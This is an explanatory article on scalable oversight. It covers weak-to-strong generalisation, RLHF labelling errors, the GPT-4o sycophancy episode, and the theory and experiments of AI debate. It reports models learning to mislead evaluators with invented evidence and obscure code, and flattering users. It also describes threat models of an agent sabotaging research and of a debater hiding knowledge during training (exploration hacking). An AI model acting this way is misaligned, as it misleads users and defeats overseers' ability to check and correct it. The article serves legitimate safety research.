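First, if the labeller's mistakes are random, they pick the wrong answer one time in five whatever the answers look like. The reward model could learn to prefer the correct answer, which matches 800 of the 1,000 labels, or the confident answer, which matches 680 (640 from the 800 pairs where the confident answer is correct and 40 from the 200 where it is wrong). Training favours the first rule because it fits better, and a reward model that follows it picks the correct answer in all 1,000 pairs, although a fifth of its labels were wrong.

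If the labellers instead always choose the confident answer, confidence predicts every label. They still make exactly 200 mistakes, so an audit would find the same 80% accuracy.

| | Random mistakes | Mistakes in favour of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 800 | 800 |
| Labels that fit "the correct answer wins" | 800 | 800 |
| Labels that fit "the confident answer wins" | 680 | 1,000 |
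| Correct choices by the reward model in the 200 pairs where the confident answer is wrong | 200 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning then makes the second case worse. The policy learns to sound confident about everything, so both answers in each new pair sound confident, and a reward model that scores only confidence falls from 80% accuracy to chance, 50%. Real labellers are less consistent than this, so a real reward model would probably learn a mixture of the two rules.

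In the random case, the reward model also needs some idea of which medical answers are correct to find the better rule, and it gets this from pretraining. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* gives a proof that a strong model can outdo weak feedback in this way when the feedback draws out knowledge the model already has. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the gain. The weak supervisor has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Training also has to stop before the strong model fits the supervisor's mistakes too closely.

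Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake in the labels matters. In one test, the students were simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions, using sets of labels with equal accuracy. A student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when they came from a supervisor whose labeling rule it could reproduce exactly. In another test, the researchers flipped the correct labels of the longest questions until the error rate matched a small model's. The student learned this pattern much faster than it learned the small model's own mistakes.

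"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels by agreeing. The average performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, meaning the student performed barely better than its supervisor. Chatbot users often state their opinions in their questions too, and if they reward agreement, the model can easily learn to agree.

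### Training on easy cases

Labellers probably make most of their mistakes on hard questions. These errors are systematic, but many easy comparisons still have reliable labels. A reward model might learn from those comparisons what a good answer looks like and apply that to hard questions, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. To study this separately from the effect of wrong labels, they train a model on easy examples with correct labels and test it on hard ones.

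Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on the full range. The models improved on puzzles well above the cutoff, often up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as they had without any puzzle training, or slightly worse.

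On language tasks, the researchers defined an example's difficulty by the size of model needed to get it right reliably. Training on harder examples generally gave better results than training on the same number of easy ones, though large models often did well when trained on easy ones. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 ranked the examples by difficulty, and models trained on only the easiest 30% or 50% generalised very well. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even when the extra context made them easier for a small model, so some of the examples it ranked as hard may not have been.

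If the chess result carried over to RLHF, a reward model trained by contractors who can label ordinary bugs might also recognise somewhat subtler ones, but not the subtlest. This is only an analogy, because the chess models learned to choose moves rather than judge them.

A more recent test is closer to what a reward model does. In their work on automated weak-to-strong research, Jiaxin Wen and others at Anthropic included a task in which a model judges whether a program is correct. They trained on programming problems of easy to medium difficulty and tested on medium-hard to very hard ones. Most of the standard methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap. The labels came from a small model, so the score reflects both wrong labels and the step up in difficulty, and we can't tell from it which lowered the score more.

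One of the techniques that AI agents had found on chat data also failed on code. It relied on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Generalisation from weak labels may therefore fail on the hard subjects where developers most need it, if the model's judgments on those subjects aren't already good.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

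The best-known experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to fool people is in an earlier paper by Jiaxin Wen, Zhong and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained two 7-billion-parameter models and had people evaluate their output before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice between two options. The other wrote programs for competition-style problems.

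The researchers used three reward signals. Two were reward models for the questions, one trained on human judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' replies. The third was for programming and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. These tests stood in for human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

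Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced each answer or program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
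|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but it had failed the evaluator's first test.

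Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and experiments and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They object to the original study's evidence, but don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. Jiaxin Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

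The original study did check its training code by rewarding actual correctness, and the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. That is evidence that the reinforcement learning worked, but it doesn't answer the objection that the rewards in the main experiments were unrealistic. Until someone reproduces the effect with a corrected setup, the figures in the table at most illustrate what a policy can do with a badly flawed reward, and they aren't a reliable estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

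Even without the bugs, the experiment would be only a partial test of supervision by weaker evaluators. The readers and programmers were short of time, which is the problem the 2016 definition of scalable oversight describes, but they weren't less capable than a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers list as a limitation that they didn't vary the evaluators' ability.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

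Sycophancy is a systematic error, and there is plenty of other evidence for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as a model's tendency to endorse a false belief signalled in the user's prompt, and measures it by how often the model agrees with such prompts. If a model agrees with 30 out of 100 users who each imply something false, its score is 0.3. Even knowledgeable labellers can cause sycophancy if they like being agreed with.

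OpenAI documented a case in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

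OpenAI repeated the error in its tests before launch. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect if the model had learned to exploit users' approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released it. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so clearly different from those the company wanted. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began a full rollback the next day.

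This is the clearest evidence from production that reinforcement learning can amplify a bias in people's ratings. The evidence is limited because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, gave no figures, and had changed several things at once. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback, and pointed to wording that could have contributed to the behavior. Testers had sensed a problem before launch, and OpenAI could see from early use within days that something was wrong, so the episode isn't an example of errors too subtle for people to detect.

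*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a research experiment that compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

Later training can reverse the effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share a pretrained base but had different post-training. Sycophancy was roughly ten times lower in Llama 3.3. But sycophancy rose by a factor of 3.6 when another developer trained Mistral-7B on preference data to make Zephyr-7B. Training aimed directly at sycophancy cut it from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model.

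Developers can correct a systematic error once they can identify and measure it. This probably helps explain why RLHF has remained usable, since some systematic errors, such as flattery, are easy to recognise when someone looks for them. A bias shared by the labellers, testers and developers would be much harder to remove, because nobody would know to collect data to correct it.

### RLHF compared with the designed experiment

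Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment may have been easier than supervising superhuman models. One is that future models may copy human errors more readily than large models now copy a small model's errors. In their tests, the largest models copied the small supervisor's mistakes less often than medium-sized ones did. But the labellers in ordinary RLHF are already people, so the warning may apply to some extent today.

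The other difference is that the pretraining data already contains human judgments on many of the test tasks. A model that has read similar science questions with their answers may need only a hint to answer correctly. Ordinary RLHF benefits from this too, as long as somebody has written down the relevant knowledge. A contractor's uninformed preference can bring out medical knowledge because the training data includes text written by doctors. The model would have no such text to draw on for work that no person has ever done well.

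The researchers tested this second difference with image models pretrained without labels. An older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised two of them, which reached 60.7% and 64.2%, closing 58% and 42% of the gap. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labels in pretraining, at least at recognising objects in pictures.

A third difference, which affects RLHF directly, is that Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a reward model predicted preferences but did not train a policy against it. They name this step as a question for future work. A reward model could be more accurate than its labellers on a fixed set of answers and still contain errors that a policy would learn to exploit, as with the rule about confidence in the worked example.

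Production training also usually lacks the designed experiment's ceiling, and without one a developer can't calculate the performance gap recovered for RLHF. Published accounts of released models rarely give even the labellers' accuracy. In the CriticGPT trial, second labellers sometimes found serious problems in answers that the first had called flawless, which hints at how accurate labellers are but doesn't show whether their errors were random. Burns and colleagues suggest getting closer to the human case by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors.

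If RLHF counts as weak-to-strong training, then the claim that nobody has used the method in production is false, and developers have been using it without measuring whether it works. But they began before the method had a name, so their use of it isn't evidence of whether they accepted the 2023 proposal. The term would also cover almost any training on unreliable labels, a long-standing field of study in which Burns and colleagues place their work. It is more useful when reserved for cases where a developer takes deliberate steps to make a model depart from its supervisor's mistakes, or at least measures whether it does.

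Under this narrower definition, RLHF is the baseline that a weak-to-strong technique has to improve on, because developers already get whatever generalisation ordinary training produces. There seems to be room for improvement, since plain training on a weak model's labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on ChatGPT preference data. But Wen and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no clear gain, because the model's preferences between the two answers in each pair were too weak before training to correct the labels. The researchers suspected that they had asked in the wrong way, since they had made the model choose A or B in a single word without letting it reason first.

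## What the theory of debate has and has not proved

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a judge who watches two perfect players debate can settle questions far too hard for the judge alone. Researchers have since tried to prove something similar for players with realistic limits, and have only partly succeeded. The lack of a full proof would help explain why debate has stayed out of production training if developers were waiting for one, though they adopted RLHF without a proof that the trained model would do better than its labellers.

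### The 2018 theorem

The theorem belongs to complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. The problems this judge can settle depend on what the players show it:

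| What the judge sees | Problems it can settle | Closest kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | P | Supervised learning |
| A proposed solution | NP | Reinforcement learning with one model |
| A solution and one objection | Σ₂P, a larger class | A game of two rounds |
| A debate that may grow longer with the question | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

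A small version of one of the paper's examples shows how a short debate can settle a large question. Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, but there are six. At each turn, she must split the range in half and state a count for each half. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

```
1–16: Alice says 7 (true count 6)
├─ 1–8: says 4 (true count 4)
└─ 9–16: says 3 (true count 2)        Bob disputes this half
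   ├─ 9–12: says 1 (true count 1)
   └─ 13–16: says 2 (true count 1)    Bob disputes this half
      ├─ 13–14: says 1 (true count 1)
      └─ 15–16: says 1 (true count 0) Bob disputes this half
         ├─ 15: says it is prime      the judge checks: 15 = 3 × 5
         └─ 16: says it is not prime
```

Alice's two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob keeps choosing a half with a wrong count until Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks only four additions and one number. If Alice had said six, she could have given correct counts for every half, and Bob could not have won. The same debate about all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, takes 100 turns.

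The general proof is short. Alice can force a win if she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge votes for her. A textbook result shows that every PSPACE problem can be put in this form, so that the answer is "yes" exactly when Alice can force a win.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". Real models and people break at least four of the assumptions:

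- *Unlimited computing power.* Bob has to know the true count in every range he looks at.
- *Perfect play.* Training may not produce it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because nobody lies, and then lose to a player that starts lying again.
- *A judge that follows the rules exactly.* People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so Alice could open with a popular falsehood.
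- *Questions that split cleanly.* Players can debate a long simulation by halving it, but only if each step has one correct outcome. If chance is involved, Alice can present a run of accidents that are plausible one by one and would almost never happen together.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Limited computing power caused trouble in practice. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates about physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They had changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. One dishonest strategy, which they called the obfuscated argument, still worked after all the changes, and they had no fix for it.

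Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but he can't tell which step is wrong, and neither can Alice. If he challenges a step at random, the judge finds it correct 99 times out of 100. Bob would have to check 50 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest one can look the same as a dishonest one. Even if all 100 steps are right, a dishonest Bob can say there is probably a mistake somewhere but he doesn't know where. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a correct step and two players who disagree about the rest.

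Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. The first step is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Bob knows that F is false, but this doesn't help him find the false step. Alice can then split each step in a similar way, and after seven rounds she has 128 steps, exactly one of which is false.

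Bob might sometimes persuade the judge by arguing that the whole argument looks suspicious. For example, if someone claims that a huge number is prime because various ranges contain no factors, Bob could explain that the claim relies on a search nobody can carry out. But an expert's suspicion often comes from having seen many similar problems, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that debate can convey that kind of knowledge to a layperson.

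They concluded that the hope raised by the 2018 theorem was "overly optimistic". If the honest player has only polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA, which are roughly those where a player could write out the whole proof and a judge could check it. The class still includes problems whose proofs are too long for an unaided person, but not those with the exponentially large arguments that made PSPACE attractive.

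Iterated amplification has a version of the same problem. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and the resulting wrong answer may look as well supported as a right one. A reader asked Barnes and Christiano whether this was the main reason research interest in amplification had declined, but got no reply.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making the players write everything out. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest player and the judge have limited work to do. In its simplest form, the protocol has three steps:

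1. Alice writes a complete chain of reasoning for her answer, in steps small enough for a person to check.
2. Bob reads the chain and points to a step he disputes.
3. A person judges that step, and the verdict decides the debate.

In the 100-step example, Alice can no longer leave in a step that nobody can settle. She has to expand it until each part is checkable. Bob can then go through the whole chain, predicting what a person would say at each point, and find the error.

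The honest player is guaranteed to win with a polynomial amount of work even if the liar has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract, where a human rater would see the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. They also prove a version for human judgments that vary at random, and use Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check its main theorem.

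The theorem applies only if the model can produce reasoning that careful people could check in full, given enough time. In a later paper, Brown-Cohen and others give the example of a programmer, who would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The model has to write all of this even though the judge doesn't have to read it all. The method can't handle knowledge that a model is unable to spell out as a chain of checkable steps.

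### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting claims into parts, which spares the players from writing everything out. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
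2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. She also states whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol works out what these imply for the claim above.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new estimates move in the direction she predicted and loses if they move the other way. Bob's reward is the reverse.
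5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

To see why this defeats obfuscation, take the 100 steps again. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that he has no idea which, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, or zero. If she could recognise the false step, Bob could too, because the theorem allows him somewhat more computing power than she has. (In the real protocol Alice would offer only a few subclaims at a time, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims. That is 64 for two and about a billion for ten.)

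An honest Alice also has trouble with this kind of argument. If all 100 steps are true and Bob still rates each at 99%, she wins every bet but earns only 0.01 on each. Training would have to detect that small difference to tell a true argument from a false one.

The protocol therefore needs arguments that can tolerate small errors, which the researchers call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. In their example, two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. To deny the conclusion, Bob would have to give every favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice could win 0.25 by betting against him on any of them. If a conclusion needs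 all of its ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of times Alice splits a claim. With five splits and ρ = 4, that is around 1,000 debates. If each of the five splits produces ten subclaims, all of them necessary, it is around 100,000, which is also the number of steps in the whole argument, so debate is no more efficient than picking branches at random.

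If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs, where every step matters, to a program such as Lean, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. Nobody yet knows how many of the questions developers care about have stable arguments.

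The proof shows that for every Alice there is a Bob of modest size who stops her profiting from false answers, but it also leaves open whether training would find him. Each step of the procedure that constructs this Bob requires the true answers, so the procedure "cannot be run" and training would have to find him some other way.

The theory is also still changing. In a footnote to the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error. Three of the authors found and fixed it, tracing it to how the preprint defined stability. The corrected guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one, and the researchers believed that some such limit was necessary. By October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) claimed a simpler protocol that works in the worst case for the same class of stable problems. If that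 proof is correct, the guarantee is no longer limited to averages, but it still requires stability.

### A safety case and its gaps

A theorem about a game is one part of an argument that a particular AI system is safe. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketched what the rest might look like in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs covers an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works for, say, 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

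A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small after release, because debate training continues while the agent works.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and gets one in a thousand wrong, the developer should expect about one bad action. If successful sabotage takes at least 20 bad actions, the agent is very unlikely to manage it, as long as it can't coordinate with later sessions. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as though an adversary had chosen it.

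The sketch can't yet support the first claim. An agent might avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob could know how to expose Alice's sabotage but keep quiet throughout training. Buhl and colleagues list ideas for detecting this but say they don't know how to rule it out. They also can't show that ordinary training methods would reach good play in a realistic time.

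For the second claim, they expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over training, but their shared biases won't. They list no evidence of stability. They also point to truths that may be hard to defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising. Another problem they raise is falsehoods that survive because a player quietly uses a word in different senses in different branches of the debate.

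The last two claims fail in high-stakes settings. If a single action can do great harm, correcting the agent afterwards is too late, and even a low error rate is too high. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument to such cases but say they are far from confident.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that players can debate honestly and within the rules and still reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

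### Certifying answers and learning to give them

Most of the theory concerns whether a judge can recognise a correct answer after two capable players have argued about it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that this leaves out half the problem. Debate is a way of training models, and the players may be unable to learn a winning strategy even if one exists. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that PSPACE is the right measure, because even a very capable AI is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of PSPACE problems, and its advantage over people probably lies in facts and patterns it has learned.

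In their model, the players receive a stream of questions. For each one, Alice proposes an answer, the two players debate, and they learn only the judge's verdict, not the correct answer. At first, they don't know exactly how the judge decides. The measure of success is how few wrong answers Alice proposes.

In some constructed cases, opposed players can't learn the task at all, while players who cooperate learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. A player who only wants to win may choose arguments that reveal little about how the judge thinks, whereas a cooperative player can raise objections to find out. This runs against the usual reason for making debate a zero-sum game. But Irving and colleagues avoided cooperation because nobody has an independent test of honesty, so players who share a reward could agree on the same lie.

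Mistaken verdicts also do more damage than in ordinary learning. Lechner and colleagues show that on some problems, players who would make d mistakes with a perfect judge make at least a constant multiple of d × k mistakes if k of the verdicts are wrong. A standard online learner, which sees the true labels except for k corrupted ones, can limit its mistakes to about k plus a term that matters less over time. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore leave the players wrong considerably more often than that, however long they train.

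These are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't show that language models would behave this way. The errors can fall wherever they do the most harm, so the result doesn't contradict Buhl and colleagues' expectation that random mistakes will cancel out, but it adds weight to their concern about systematic mistakes.

### Did unfinished theory keep debate out of production?

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it kept debate out of production training because the theory was unfinished. Statements by Hubinger, Leike and Shah point to other reasons, including a lack of need and weak results on fuzzy tasks.

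There is some evidence of an indirect effect. Barnes and Christiano, two leading researchers, found the obfuscated argument problem, and this open problem led them to turn some of their attention to other approaches, such as ways to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer through debate. If others made the same choice, debate would have matured more slowly, and product teams would have had less to adopt. But their report doesn't establish how many others did, or whether any company had considered debate for a released model.

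The experience with RLHF and constitutional AI is evidence against the idea that missing proofs directly kept debate out of production. Both methods went into released models without a proof that the reward would lead to good behaviour, and RLHF had known weaknesses. Developers tried them, looked at the results and corrected what they could, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A company that works this way has little reason to require a proof only for debate.

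Defenders of the theoretical explanation can reply that trial and error works when people can see the errors, whereas debate was meant for answers that people can't check. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on will lead back to something that a human fully understood. If a dishonest player can win with an obfuscated argument, the training will look successful and falsely reassure the developer. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an honest admission of ignorance would be fine but "successful lies could be disastrous".

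This is a good reason not to rely on debate as proof that a superhuman system is honest, but a weaker reason to leave debate out of training. A developer could use it on today's tasks, where people can still check a sample of the results, and treat any improvement as a bonus. Developers instead adopted an AI judge working alone, which has no better guarantee against unnoticed errors. Anyone who rejects debate for lack of a proof but accepts an unaided judge for the same answers is applying a double standard, unless they think that training a model to argue is dangerous in itself. Irving and colleagues took that worry seriously but noted that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit flaws in its reward.

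Google DeepMind's work suggests that a company doesn't need a finished theory to try debate. Some of its researchers were proving theorems about debate while Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model with it. The proofs for the two repairs don't cover the version used in that training, which has a single critique, and the lack of better theorems about splitting claims into parts wasn't an obstacle to it.

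Timing is another possible test of the explanation, though so far a weak one. If the explanation is right, adoption should have picked up once the theory improved. Doubly-efficient debate has been available since 2023 with no documented production use, but it still required every argument to be written out in full. The repair that removed this requirement got a corrected proof only recently, so there has been little time for anyone to act on it.

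In 2018, Irving and colleagues warned that if a model has to spend some of its capacity on playing the debate game instead of answering questions, debate will produce weaker systems than other training and is "less likely to be used". They also worried that needing human input would put debate at a disadvantage against methods that can run in simulation. Solving the obfuscated argument problem would not remove either of these practical obstacles. Buhl and colleagues still list as an open question whether obfuscated arguments emerge in training as predicted.

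## Experiments on debate, from judge accuracy to training

The theorems about debate apply to debaters trained to debate very well, but most experiments have skipped the training and measured only how often a judge reached the right verdict. This is a reasonable first check, since a debate that confuses the judge would also produce unreliable rewards in training. The results ranged from no effect to clear gains, and much of the difference came from what the researchers let the judge see.

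### Debates about short stories

Early experiments with people in every role found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with up to three quotations. The judges had 90 seconds to look through the story and decide. They did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not help them further.

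The writers had worked separately, so nobody had answered the other side's case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a counter-argument to each case and gave judges up to five minutes. The judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

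Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could quote the story, and the software certified each quotation as genuine, but one round of debate revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge could stop after any round and received a score of

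log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Moving from 80% to 83% was worth about as much as one more round cost, so judges had a reason to stop early, as a busy supervisor would.

Debate now helped judges, who were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the evidence. As debaters and consultants become more skilful, the first kind of mistake should become rarer and the second more common, as supporters of debate hope. But when GPT-4 argued instead of people, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest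 that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at argument or deception, or that their instructions hadn't brought those abilities out.

Stronger results with language models followed a few months later. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that debate between models beat consultancy on the same kind of story question, again with the text hidden from the judge.

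### Why hidden text flatters debate

Hiding the story from the judge creates an artificial handicap that the debaters can easily remove. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around, and one debater quotes the line in which he receives the order. The quote improves the judge's verdict by supplying a missing fact, whether or not the argument around it helps the judge reason better.

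A developer who wants an AI judge to rate an answer about a document can simply give the judge the document. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that, on questions about a hidden text, judges who read a debate did better than judges who answered without the text, but worse than judges who could read it. The certified quotations also gave the judge evidence that neither debater could fake, which isn't available for the steps of a mathematical argument.

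The same Google DeepMind study tested debate on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, including mathematics, logic and science questions. It covered nine tasks in all, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four judges of different strengths. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge was weaker than the debaters and had all the information they had, debate was only slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, or no better.

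Debate beat consultancy more easily because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If a model would choose the correct answer to 80% of questions, a judge who always agreed with it would be right 80% of the time, but assigning the sides cuts that to 50%. Kenton and his co-authors therefore also let the consultant, or one of the two debaters, choose which answer to defend. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. With debate, they were slightly less likely than with consultancy to accept a right choice, but much better at rejecting a wrong one. This result matters more for training than the overall win over consultancy, because a bad reward would reinforce the errors a model makes by its own choice.

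### When a critic helps the judge

None of these comparisons quite matches the choice a developer faces. In RLAIF, the judge rates an answer that a stronger model has already written, rather than answering the question alone. Elasky and colleagues built their May 2026 experiments around that situation, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In their version of consultancy, the first model defended its own answer, with no critic.

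They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the solution itself instead of summarising the models' claims.

| Task | Debater, judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
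|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

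In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and debate made the judge about as accurate as the critic. In the other two, the critic was not meaningfully better at this than the judge, and the judge also checked less after reading the critic's opinion. The debater was a better problem solver than the judge in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

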